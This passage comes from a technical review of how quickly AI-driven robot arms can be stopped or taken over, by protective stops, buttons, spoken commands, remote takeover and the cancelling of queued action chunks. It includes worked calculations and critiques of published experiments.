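If the robot takes 0.73 seconds or more to react, the person can walk the whole available distance before it begins to brake, so no arm speed is slow enough to protect them. A stop path with a reaction time of 1.41 seconds therefore could not protect anyone at this workstation.

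Slowing the robot therefore reduces the required distance by a larger percentage when the reaction is already fast. If the reaction takes 0.1 seconds, halving the arm's speed in the earlier case to 0.25 metres a second, with the same deceleration, cuts the distance by 42%, from 0.77 to 0.44 metres. If the reaction takes 1.41 seconds, the distance falls by only 18%, from 3.52 to 2.87 metres, because most of that distance comes from the person's walking.

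A common complaint is that the formula stops robots too often. It assumes that the person keeps walking toward the arm at a constant speed, but people also turn away or stand still. Parma and colleagues simulated about 4.2 hours of picking and placing, using recorded human movements. An arm governed by the formula averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its route. With a controller that also used the person's acceleration to predict how close the person would come, the arm completed 994 laps.

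Prediction does not explain all of that difference, because only the second controller could swerve off its path. A swerving arm can hit a fixture or confuse the person beside it. The experiment shows why designers are tempted to relax the formula's assumptions, but a shorter reaction time recovers some of the lost speed without relaxing any of them.

### Assumptions that change the answer

A short separation distance in a publication may reflect a favourable input rather than a fast robot. The person's speed has the largest effect. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres a second because the workspace is small. With its other values and constant deceleration, the required distance is about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres a second, it would be 0.53 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains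 that 1.6 metres a second is the value to use under ISO/TS 15066 unless the system monitors the person's speed.

The reaction time may also cover only part of the path. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example with a robot speed of 5 metres a second and a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of a 500 Hz controller. The resulting separation distance is 0.236 metres before sensor allowances. If the sensor and its software took another 100 milliseconds to detect the person, the distance would grow by 0.66 metres, to about 0.9 metres. The example's braking distance also looks too short. It allows 0.05 metres, but a robot that brakes steadily from 5 metres a second in the stated 100 milliseconds travels 0.25 metres.

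*Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates a distance of 1.17 metres using half the robot's maximum speed, on the grounds that the robot slows down during a stop. This is reasonable for the braking distance, but the robot has not begun to slow during the reaction time. Using the full speed for that period would add 10 centimetres.

Some people fall outside the assumptions. ISO 13855 covers people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces with adult workers and excludes consumer robots. For a humanoid in a home, 1.6 metres a second is therefore a figure borrowed from industry. In the worked case, a child running toward the arm at 3 metres a second would raise the distance for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds from 0.77 to 1.33 metres.

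### Making contact tolerable

In the worked case, the person and the arm would need to stay 0.56 metres apart even if the robot reacted instantly, so the robot could not hand someone a cup. For such tasks designers use *power and force limiting*, in which the robot moves slowly and gently enough that contact does not injure the person. The robot should still stop when it touches someone, but safety no longer depends on it stopping before contact.

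ISO/TS 15066 set force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. It allows a force of 140 newtons on the chest, hands or fingers when the robot clamps them, and 280 newtons in a brief impact. The limits are now in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, unchanged according to Hartmann and colleagues. The annex is formally guidance, but the binding text refers to it, and installers must measure the forces and pressures their robot produces. Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more harm through a small area. Spreading 140 newtons over four square centimetres instead of one cuts the pressure to a quarter, which is why rounded edges and padding help.

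Clamping has the lower limit because the body part cannot move away. In a brief impact, the robot knocks the hand aside and the force soon falls. If the gripper presses the hand against a table, the motors keep pushing and the force rises until the arm stops. An arm that then locks its brakes may keep squeezing the hand, so the override also needs a way to release the person.

For a brief impact, Yang and colleagues turn the force limit into a speed limit:

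v_max = F_max / √(k × μ), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m_H and m_R are the effective masses of the body region and the robot, meaning the mass that each contributes to the collision. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) also derives a cap on the robot's speed, but from a limit on the energy passed to the person.

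As an illustration, take a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The combined mass μ is 8 kilograms, and the 280-newton limit gives a maximum speed of 0.63 metres a second. In the same simple model, the force peaks a quarter of an oscillation after first contact:

t = (π / 2) × √(μ / k) ≈ 28 ms

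The first Helix planner takes at least 111 milliseconds per cycle, so the impact would be over before the planner had processed an image of it. The speed limit must therefore already be in force when contact begins.

The robot has about as little time when a person's chest is clamped. If the arm keeps moving at 0.25 metres a second, the force reaches 140 newtons after 5.6 millimetres, or 22 milliseconds. If the arm can decelerate at 10 metres per second squared, braking takes 3.1 of those millimetres, which leaves 10 milliseconds to detect the contact and start to brake. At 0.5 metres a second the braking distance is 12.5 millimetres, so this arm could not keep the force below 140 newtons however quickly it reacted.

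Yang and colleagues present the impact formula as a preliminary check that does not replace contact tests. The formula also assumes the robot is blunt, but an arm carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil can cause serious injury well below the force limit. Hartmann and colleagues note that the new standard calls for a specific risk assessment of contact with the face or head. They expect separation monitoring, which keeps people and robots apart, to remain the better choice for fast work.

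### Time scales by purpose

These calculations give a rough time scale for each kind of override. For contact response, it is the time the force on a clamped chest takes to reach 140 newtons, which is 56 milliseconds when the arm moves at 0.1 metres a second and 11 milliseconds at 0.5 metres a second. The range for a protective stop comes from solving the ISO 13855 formula for time, using distances of 1 to 1.5 metres and DGUV's finest sensor.

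The range for a stop by a human observer assumes that the endangered person starts 1.6 to 3.2 metres from the hazard and walks toward it. The person would walk 2 metres in the 1.25 seconds of the earlier button-press example, so anyone who starts closer than that needs automatic protection.

A spoken correction, such as "the other cup", must take effect before the gripper reaches the wrong cup. At 0.25 metres a second, a reach of 0.5 to 1 metre takes 2 to 4 seconds, and speaking the correction uses up part of that time.

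If the controller is holding the arm still in a safe position, the arm's motion sets no deadline for replanning. The range in the table covers one or two planning steps in Sangchai and colleagues' system, at about 7 seconds each.

| Purpose | Start and end of timing | Time scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact response | First touch to end of forward motion | 10–60 ms | Force limit from ISO/TS 15066; stiffness and speeds are engineering judgement |
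| Protective stop | Detection to standstill | 0.3–0.6 s | Formula and walking speed from ISO 13855; distances and choice of sensor are engineering judgement |
| Human stop | Start of hazard to standstill | 1–2 s | Engineering judgement, using the standard's walking speed |
| Spoken correction | Start of speech to motion toward the new goal | 2–4 s | Engineering judgement |
| Replanning with the arm held still | Request to new task step | 7–14 s | Engineering judgement, based on one system's planning time |

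## Overrides by button, voice or taking control

When a human observer stops the robot, much of the 1 to 2 seconds allowed passes before the robot receives any signal. The observer has to notice the danger, decide to intervene, and then press a button, speak or take hold of the controls. Faster software shortens only the stages after that, when the signal travels to the robot and the robot responds.

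### Noticing, deciding and pressing

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, treat the human part of a stop as a sum:

T = T_p + T_d + T_m

T_p is the time a person needs to see the arm's movement and recognise it as dangerous. It is typically 50 to 200 milliseconds, but can be longer if the arm is hard to see or the person is busy. T_d is the time to decide whether to press the button, and T_m is the time the hand takes to reach it. For T_m they use Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

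T_m = I_m × log₂(D / S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size, and I_m is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 4 centimetres wide, the formula gives 0.11 to 0.19 seconds from 10 centimetres away and 0.28 to 0.47 seconds from 60 centimetres away.

*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) measured only the hand movement. Twelve young men held a mock teach pendant and watched an industrial robot repeat a task. When the arm moved erratically, they lifted their fingers from a touch pad, which started the timer, and hit the stop button. Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds. Buttons on the front of the pendant were quickest to reach, and one-inch buttons were faster than half-inch ones in all ten positions tested.

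The decision to press the button is harder to time. In Helander and colleagues' model, the observer sees a movement that may be normal or dangerous and presses the button if it looks dangerous enough. If the observer has a strong reason to avoid needless stops, perhaps because a manager wants the production line to keep moving, they wait for stronger evidence and are more likely to miss a real danger.

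*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop where dancers moved with robot arms. One operator kept her hand over a red button and pressed it when the end of the arm came close to a dancer's thigh. She said afterwards that she had worried about shutting down the robot while the dancer was enjoying the session, and had been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly. Operators therefore need to practise with the real button and to know that nobody will blame them for a needless stop.

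### Alert subjects and people caught by surprise

Helander and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button if it went past its usual end point. The men had practised and knew the arm would sometimes overrun.

They also cite a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues that came closer to a real surprise. Subjects pressed a button on the pendant to raise the robot's arm, but the arm moved toward them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button.

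| Experiment | What was timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | Fingers leaving the pad to button press | 0.11–0.17 s |
| Helander and colleagues, arm at 45 cm/s | Start of overrun to stop | About 0.25 s |
| Helander and colleagues, arm at 15 cm/s | Start of overrun to stop | About 0.40 s |
| Sugimoto and colleagues | Start of wrong movement to button press | 0.53 s on average; 1.42 s at two standard deviations above average |

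Subjects in the study by Helander and colleagues reacted sooner to the faster arm because its overrun was easier to see. The faster arm still travelled further before stopping, 10.9 centimetres compared with 6 for the slower one. The subjects' reaction times equal these distances divided by the arm's speed, so the times appear to include any delay in the robot's own stop.

When a design relies on people to override the robot, the slow responses in Sugimoto and colleagues' experiment matter more than the average. At 25 centimetres a second, a common limit for programming a robot at close range, an arm travels 13 centimetres in 0.53 seconds and 36 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. The programmer's face may be only 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm.

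Working conditions slow people further. In Beauchamp (1989), *A study of human performance*, nine subjects watched for unexpected robot movements. The arm travelled further before they responded when they had a demanding task, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, or when the light was very dim (10 lux). Above 100 lux, extra light made no difference. None of these experiments tested people who had watched a reliable robot for months and stopped expecting it to fail.

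The signal's travel time adds to the person's reaction time. A wired button adds little, but a wireless one depends on its radio link. *Athena* (2026) describes a rescue robot with a wireless stop, which its designers switched 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall. They timed how long the robot took to restore power on command as a stand-in for stopping, because a radio message takes about the same time whatever it contains. In the worst case, the radio delay added as much time as the person's reaction took. If messages stop arriving, the robot cuts its own power after 300 milliseconds.

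In the earlier illustrative example, the arm stopped 0.35 seconds after the button was pressed. Adding an alert subject's 0.40-second response gives 0.75 seconds. With the slow response of 1.42 seconds, the total is 1.77 seconds, and a failed radio link could raise it to about 2.07 seconds. A surprised observer with a wireless button can therefore exceed the 2-second range, while an alert observer with a wired button has some time to spare.

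### The spoken stop in the UR3e experiment

Saying "stop" saves the time needed to reach a button, but the robot has to recognise the word. Sangchai and colleagues combined speech with language-model planning on a UR3e arm, after testing the software on a simulated UR5.

The planner has two versions. In the direct version, a language model writes a list of subtasks. In the formal version, it translates the request into a formal planning language, and a conventional solver works out the steps. The direct version completed all of its test tasks, while the formal version completed 91% but can guarantee that a plan is logically valid.

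The tool-calling layer, the second language-model agent, can call only a fixed set of functions, such as moving the gripper in a straight line. The language models therefore never write code that runs on the robot. MoveIt2 plans each movement around obstacles, and Universal Robots' ROS 2 driver sends it to the arm.

A separate speech program records continuously, sends the audio to the online transcription service AssemblyAI, and repeatedly checks whether a result is ready. It passes an instruction to the planner only if it ends with the word "execute". An earlier version waited for three seconds of silence instead. The word "STOP" bypasses the planner and halts the arm, which stays halted until someone says "OKAY".

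This stop took an average of 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds during motion. From this, Sangchai and colleagues conclude that a person can interrupt the robot "regardless of the complexity of the current AI task", and that the result proves such systems need not compromise hardware safety.

### What the 1.41 seconds can support

A planning step in the same system took about 7 seconds, so a stop that had to wait for a whole step would usually have taken longer than 1.41 seconds. The result therefore fits the description of a word that bypasses the planner. But users could review the plan before the arm moved, so the planner may already have finished when the stop tests began, in which case there was no planning step to wait for.

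Sangchai and colleagues had no version that coupled planning with motion control for comparison. They also don't report comparing stops during simple tasks with stops during complex ones, which they would need to do to show that task complexity doesn't affect stopping.

They also give no number of trials, no slowest time and no definition of "±". In their speech-recognition results the symbol marks a 95% confidence interval, but it may mean something else here. Suppose they ran ten trials. The three usual meanings then lead to different estimates of a slow stop, taken here as two standard deviations above the average:

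| Meaning of ± 0.14 s | Implied standard deviation | Slow stop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.14 s | 1.69 s |
| 95% confidence interval of the average | 0.20 s | 1.80 s |
| Standard error of the average | 0.44 s | 2.30 s |

Sangchai and colleagues do not break their published time of 1.41 seconds into stages. *HemiBot* describes a rehabilitation robot that also stops through MoveIt 2. Its software issues the stop command within about 33 milliseconds of a stop message, but its designers did not measure how long the arm then took to halt. If Sangchai and colleagues' software is similarly fast, speech recognition, braking or both took up nearly all of the 1.41 seconds. They do not say whether they timed the physical arm or the simulated one, so the figure may not include any real braking.

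There is little evidence that the system reliably recognises "stop". The recognition results give each of three speakers a score of 1/1 for the word. The totals for the other sentences match their word counts, so 1/1 apparently means that each person said "stop" once and the software recognised it. Three successes are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

The conclusion about hardware safety does not follow from a voice-stop time, because the arm's hard-wired stops work without the speech program and would work equally well if the spoken stop took ten seconds. To test whether the added software compromises them, testers would have to press the stop button and trigger a safety sensor while all the software is running, then compare the stop times with those of the same arm without the added software. They would also have to check that the software cannot change the safety settings.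 Sangchai and colleagues report no such tests, though hardware safety may well have been intact.

The experiment shows that ready-made parts can provide a spoken stop that takes 1.41 seconds on average, which could help prevent mistakes. If that time runs from the start of the word until the robot stands still, the user in the earlier example, where the gripper reaches the wrong cup in 2 seconds, has 0.59 seconds to notice the mistake and start speaking.

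### A stop command from the model itself

In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead let the model issue the stop. They trained a vision-language model to begin its output with special tokens, which the surrounding software treats as commands. One token starts a spoken reply, another starts an action, and a third halts the robot.

A model that is controlling an action cannot also handle a new request, so VITA-E runs two copies of the model. The active copy works with a smaller motion model to move the robot, while the standby copy listens. If the user says "stop", the standby copy produces the halt token. The software then interrupts the active copy and sends a halt command to the robot. The stop request must still go through a large model, but it does not have to wait for the active copy.

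The model needed special training to use the halt token. Liu and colleagues inserted requests such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded tasks and paired them with the correct output. The model responded correctly to stop requests in 0% of test cases before this training and 100% after it.

They then tested the whole system on a Fourier GR2 humanoid. It stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials, though a true failure rate of almost one in ten could still produce that result. They report neither a stop time nor a time limit for counting a trial as a success. Spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average in ten tests, but this doesn't measure the stop time, because the software can act on the halt token before the robot speaks and a physical stop also includes braking.

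| | Sangchai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the stop request | Online transcription and a fixed keyword | Standby copy of the model |
| Recognition or stop tests | 3 of 3 spoken words recognised | 30 of 30 stops completed |
| Stop time | 1.41 ± 0.14 s on average | Not reported |

In VITA-E's task-switching tests, the robot changed tasks when asked in 93.3% of 30 trials. In the failures, the model misclassified the new instruction as conversation and replied without changing the robot's task. A stop request in unfamiliar wording could fail in the same way. A fixed keyword avoids this error, but works only if the person remembers to use it. VITA-E can in principle respond to "leave that alone", though the published stop results do not show how well it handles different phrasings.

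### Why speech is slow, and when it fails

Saying a clear "stop" takes perhaps 0.4 seconds, and the recogniser may need most of the word to tell it from "stack" or "start". Many speech systems then wait for a pause to make sure the speaker has finished. The wait is useful for "put the red cup on the top shelf", where the last word may change the meaning, but it needlessly delays the response to "stop".

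An online service also has to receive the audio, process it and send back the text. If the robot's program checks for the result every half second, a finished transcript waits a quarter of a second on average and half a second at most. If the internet connection fails, the robot can't be stopped by voice.

*Keyword spotting* avoids most of these delays. A small model on the robot's own computer checks short, overlapping stretches of sound for one or a few fixed words. It does not transcribe the sentence, wait for a pause or use the network. The following comparison uses illustrative times for the same arm:

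| Stage | Online transcription | Keyword spotting on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "stop" | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Waiting for a pause | 500 ms | 0 ms |
| Transmission and recognition | 300 ms | 100 ms |
| Average wait for the next poll | 250 ms | 0 ms |
| Sending the stop command | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Braking | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Total | 1,780 ms | 830 ms |

With online transcription, the time from the end of the word until the program sends its command is 1,080 milliseconds, which is 700 milliseconds less than the total.

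Noise can make either method fail. A motor or a second conversation may mask the consonants that distinguish "stop" from other words, and a microphone across the room picks up more of the noise and less of the voice. Accents cause errors if the recogniser was trained mostly on other kinds of speech. Even among Sangchai and colleagues' three speakers, recognition scores for the full set of commands ranged from 95.2% to 99.8%. A frightened person may shout, which changes the sound of the word, or call out "no!" or a colleague's name instead.

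Making the recogniser more sensitive reduces missed stops but increases false alarms. It may react when someone near the robot says "the bus stop" or "don't stop". A keyword spotter that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly about three times a shift. Staff who find this annoying may switch the feature off.

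A rarer keyword would cause fewer false alarms, but people would be less likely to think of it in an emergency. It is usually better to keep "stop", accept some needless halts and make it easy to resume afterwards. Even with a well-tuned recogniser, the robot needs a physical button for times when nobody can speak or the software misses the command.

### Taking hold of the arm

Sometimes a person has to move the robot rather than just stop it, for example to lift a gripper off someone's sleeve. The most direct way is to push the arm by hand, but a controller holding a position resists until the force reaches a limit and triggers a stop.

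Hand guiding begins with a change of mode. The controller stops tracking its target, lets the joints yield and uses the motors only to support the arm's weight. It must also ignore the policy's commands, or the arm will pull against the person. The relevant latency is the time from the person's request for control until the arm yields, which may be much longer than the time until a status light first changes.

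A robot guided by hand usually has an enabling switch, which the person holds in a middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm, because a startled person may do either. This saves the time of reaching for a separate button. Beauchamp's recommended limit of 17 centimetres a second for work close to a robot applies to robots without a switch that stops them on release.

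### Taking over from a distance

A remote operator has to understand the scene through cameras before taking control. Research on partly automated cars gives an idea of how long a person needs to resume control, although driving differs from operating a robot arm.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time was the time from a request or a critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. It averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a test with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry.

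Several effects on drivers' takeover time are relevant to a robot operator's workstation. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were 1 second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that practice helps. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to an alert by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one.

Average takeover times can hide slow drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, explain that takeover times usually have a long tail, with some drivers needing much longer than average. They also calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. If the drivers in these takeovers were trained testers watching for faults, as is common in manufacturers' road trials, they were more alert than ordinary users.

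A person may need several seconds after first intervening to gain full control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle, about 7 seconds in all. In the slowest case, the second stage alone took 21.2 seconds. Attention may take even longer to recover. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a finding that drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road as they would in manual driving.

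By contrast, the eight professional driving assessors in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' study kept checking the traffic while they believed the car was driving itself, and took control 43 times without being asked. Experts who expect to intervene are therefore a poor guide to how quickly distracted users will respond.

Distraction also slows remote operators. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports a study of people supervising an automated 40-tonne truck from a remote workstation. When they were absorbed in a reading task, they took an average of 5.3 seconds longer to react to a request for intervention and 4.2 seconds longer to decide what to do.

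Such delays rule out remote takeover as the main protection for someone near a moving arm. Remotely operated vehicles deal with this by stopping first. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a process in which the vehicle alerts the operator while already bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator then connects, assesses the scene and chooses whether to drive the vehicle or assist its driving system. A robot arm can likewise hold still while the operator gets ready.

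### When the operator's command does not match the arm

Taking control can cause a sudden movement. For example, an operator may control the arm with a handle whose position sets the position of the gripper. If the handle corresponds to a point 20 centimetres to the left of the gripper when remote control begins, the arm will suddenly move the gripper to that point. A speed limit slows this unintended movement but doesn't prevent it.

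One way to keep the arm from jumping at takeover is to hold it still until the operator has moved the handle to match its position. This is predictable but takes time. Another is to track only how the handle moves after takeover, so that moving it 2 centimetres moves the gripper 2 centimetres from wherever it is. With this method, the handle may reach the end of its range before the gripper reaches its goal.

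The controller can also blend from the arm's current position to the one the handle indicates. Closing the 20-centimetre gap at 10 centimetres a second takes 2 seconds. The operator has only partial control during that time, so the takeover is not complete until the blend ends.

The arm and the operator's handle may also differ in speed. If the arm is moving at half a metre a second and the handle is still, the controller has to brake the arm to match. With the 0.3-second braking time used earlier, the arm travels another 7.5 centimetres. Video delay makes the mismatch harder to judge. If the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the arm is already 15 centimetres beyond where the operator sees it. Stopping the arm before the takeover removes both problems and leaves only the difference in position to correct.

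The operator also needs to know whether they or the policy is controlling the arm. Someone who thinks the takeover is complete may wait for the arm to respond while the policy is still moving it. The display should therefore confirm the takeover only after the controller has stopped accepting the policy's commands, not when the operator presses the button.

### Approving a plan before motion

Sangchai and colleagues also use "human in the loop" for the user's review of the plan before the robot starts, which is quite different from stopping the arm. The user can correct a mistake at that stage without any danger from a moving arm.

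Approval delays the start of the task. If planning a step takes 7 seconds and the user spends another 5 reading it, the arm starts after 12 seconds. That delay is not override latency, because the arm has not started moving. It is inconvenient, but it doesn't risk injuring someone as a slow stop does.

Users also base their approval only on what they know at the time. Asking for approval before every step gives them more chances to spot a change in the scene, but the approval screen cannot interrupt a step that has begun.

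## Cancelling queued motion and restarting

A step that has begun is hard to interrupt because the robot has already queued the commands for its next movements. A policy usually issues an action chunk, a batch of commands that may cover a second of motion. If the planner switches the target from a red cup to a blue one, the arm still carries out the commands queued for the red cup. To stop the arm and restart it safely, the software has to remove those commands without jerking the arm and make sure that none of them run after the restart.

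### How long a chunk keeps the arm moving

The simplest robots alternate between computing and moving, which *VLALagBench* (2026) calls synchronous execution. The robot takes a picture, waits while the policy computes a chunk, executes some or all of it, and takes the next picture. Let L be the time the policy takes to compute a chunk (the inference time) and D the time the arm spends executing it.

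The worst moment for something to change is just after the robot has taken its picture. The policy finishes its calculation from the old picture, the arm executes the result, and only then does the policy compute from a new picture:

longest reaction = L + D + L = D + 2L

With 50 commands at 50 Hz, D is 1 second. If L is 0.2 seconds, the longest reaction is 1.4 seconds. If the robot executes only the first 25 commands and discards the rest, D is 0.5 seconds and the longest reaction is 0.9 seconds. The 1.4-second result is close to Sangchai and colleagues' 1.41 seconds only by coincidence, because their robot has no learned policy. If the change is a new goal from the planner, the planner's computing time adds to the reaction time.

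The arm stands still during both calculations. Someone who sees it pause may lean in just before it executes a full second of motion that was computed without taking them into account. At half a metre per second, the arm would travel 50 centimetres in that time.

A hold command sent straight to a 500 Hz controller waits at most 2 milliseconds for the next control cycle, not counting message delay and braking. Comparing this with the 1.4 seconds slightly favors the hold command, because the 1.4 seconds includes the policy's processing of the picture, while the 2 milliseconds leaves out the time a person or sensor takes to detect the danger. The direct path still removes more than a second of waiting.

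### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

Asynchronous inference removes the pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes a client on the robot and a policy server that may run on another machine. The client takes commands from a queue and executes them. When the queue falls below a set fraction of a full chunk, the client sends the server a new picture and continues executing commands. When the new chunk arrives, the client merges it with what remains of the old one by replacing the overlapping commands or blending the two sets. In *SmolVLA* (2025), which introduced the method, the client requests a new chunk when 70% of the queue is left.

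The robot can also start each calculation as soon as the last one ends, which *VLALagBench* calls continuous asynchronous execution. This lets the robot use newer pictures but keeps the processor constantly busy.

*FASTER* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) calculates how much this helps. Events happen at random moments in the robot's cycle, so the reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between its shortest and longest values, and the average is halfway between them. The table applies the paper's formulas to a policy with 0.2 seconds of inference at 50 Hz.

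| Arrangement | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 50 commands executed | 0.20 s | 0.80 s | 1.40 s |
| Synchronous, 25 commands executed | 0.20 s | 0.55 s | 0.90 s |
| Asynchronous, 25 commands executed | 0.20 s | 0.45 s | 0.70 s |
| Asynchronous, 10 commands executed | 0.20 s | 0.30 s | 0.40 s |

Running inference asynchronously, with no other change, cuts average override latency by only half the inference time, here 0.1 seconds. Most of the gain comes from executing fewer commands before switching to the next chunk. The arm needs at least ten commands per chunk to keep moving during the 0.2 seconds of inference.

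### Joining one chunk to the next

Frequent switching between action chunks can make a robot's motion jerky. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm whose current chunk passes over an obstacle while the next one passes under it. The arm lurches if the client switches directly from one chunk to the other, and averaging the two may send it into the obstacle.

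Their remedy, *real-time chunking*, treats the new chunk like a damaged photograph in which one part is intact and the software has to fill in the rest. It works in four steps:

1. The software estimates how many commands, d, the arm will execute before the new chunk is ready.
2. It freezes those d commands, because the arm will carry them out anyway.
3. The policy builds the new chunk by refining random numbers over several passes. In each pass, the software pulls the start of the chunk toward the frozen commands, and pulls the next part more weakly toward the rest of the old chunk.
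4. When the new chunk is ready, the arm switches to it just after the frozen part.

The strength of the pull on command i is:

W_i = 1 for i < d
W_i = c_i × (e^c_i − 1) / (e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)
W_i = 0 for i ≥ H − s

H is the length of the chunk, s is the number of commands executed since the last calculation began, and d is the number of commands the software freezes at the start of the chunk. With H = 16, s = 5 and d = 4, the software freezes the first four commands. The weight is 0.71 on the fifth command and falls to 0.01 on the eleventh. The policy generates the last five freely. A later version of the method, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), uses only the frozen commands and trains the policy to continue from them.

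Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot in 480 trials of tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. The method kept the robot working at the same speed when they added 200 milliseconds of delay, while the synchronous version slowed it down. With 100 milliseconds or more of added delay, two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook the robot so hard that its protective stop tripped.

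The frozen commands are a drawback for an override because the policy cannot change them, whatever it sees while they run. There were about 6 of them, or 120 milliseconds' worth, in the basic set-up and about 16, or 320 milliseconds' worth, with the largest added delay. A separate stop path can still discard them.

### Predicting where the arm will be

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun et al., 2025) handles the same mismatch by changing the policy's input. Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres along its path when inference begins and will execute two more 1-centimetre commands before the new chunk is ready. VLASH gives the policy the current image and the predicted position of 12 centimetres, so the new chunk begins where the gripper will be by then.

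The policy needs training for this because existing models tend to rely on the picture and neglect the robot's position. Tang and colleagues paired each training picture with positions from slightly later moments and with the commands that followed them. In a simulation with a delay of four control steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of attempts, compared with 51.2% for a client that simply switched chunks.

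They also calculated the longest reaction time for π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The baseline was synchronous execution of 25 commands at 50 Hz, with one camera image as input.

| Graphics processor | Inference time | Longest reaction, synchronous | Longest reaction, VLASH | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 23.2 ms | 546.4 ms | 46.4 ms | 11.8 times |
| RTX 5090 | 29.4 ms | 558.8 ms | 58.8 ms | 9.5 times |
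| RTX 4090 | 32.3 ms | 564.6 ms | 64.6 ms | 8.7 times |

The saving is exactly 500 milliseconds on every processor, the time the baseline spends executing its 25 commands. Any asynchronous system with the same inference time would save as much if it ran without a break. VLASH adds accuracy at that speed. Real-time chunking took 96.8 milliseconds on the H100 because its corrections roughly double the inference time.

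The ratio also depends on the baseline. With 50 commands instead of 25, the reduction on the same H100 would be about 22.6-fold. An earlier version of the paper reported a reduction of more than 30-fold with longer action sequences and slower hardware, according to Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast*.

These reaction times come from measured inference times and a formula, so they exclude camera delay and braking. In the paper's demonstrations, a laptop with an RTX 5090 ran 15 inferences a second, which left 67 milliseconds between pictures, longer than the 58.8 milliseconds in the table. That was still fast enough for the robot to return 11 of 20 table-tennis serves with VLASH. It returned none with any of the three other methods.

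### Two delays in a split humanoid

In DASH, the split humanoid system that Wang and colleagues built, the policy has its own image encoder, so its commands can respond to a cup's movement after 50 to 100 milliseconds. Instructions must first go through the planner, which takes the 243 to 486 milliseconds calculated earlier for the largest model. The humanoid can therefore follow a moving cup closely while carrying out an instruction that the user withdrew almost half a second earlier.

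When a new DASH chunk arrives, the software skips the commands that are out of date and averages the rest with overlapping commands from earlier chunks. This smooths the motion but can also keep the arm moving when the newest chunk commands a stop. For example, if two older chunks specify 0.4 metres a second and the newest specifies zero, averaging them with equal weights produces a command to move at 0.27 metres a second.

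On a real humanoid, DASH completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, and the synchronous version completed 16. The two versions also lined up their chunks differently, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference. Little moves in their tasks except the robot, so the trials provide little evidence of how it would react to a person who walks up to it.

### Why a more responsive policy may not stop sooner

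All these methods improve the commands that the policy sends in ordinary work. A stop, however, should discard the motion that the policy had already chosen. Real-time chunking is designed to preserve that motion from one chunk to the next, and averaging does so as a side effect. A long queue keeps the arm moving smoothly through a network delay but also lets it continue outdated behaviour for longer, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

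Lu and colleagues let the robot begin responding even sooner by having the policy finish its first commands in one refining pass instead of ten and send them while it works on the rest. Whether the robot responds to a hand by stopping, swerving or continuing depends on its training, so a faster response isn't necessarily safer. Roshni Lulla of the Institute for Humane Robotics, who took no part in the VLASH work, told Live Science that "the case for improved safety is unclear to me". Lulla wants tests with a person in the room who can change the scene.

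A faster policy also doesn't shorten braking time. If an arm needs 300 milliseconds to halt from its working speed, cutting the policy's reaction time from 546 to 46 milliseconds shortens the whole stop from 846 to 346 milliseconds. A hold command sent on the direct path stops the arm in about 302 milliseconds plus message delay, whichever policy the robot runs.

### The order of a software stop

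A software stop has four operations:

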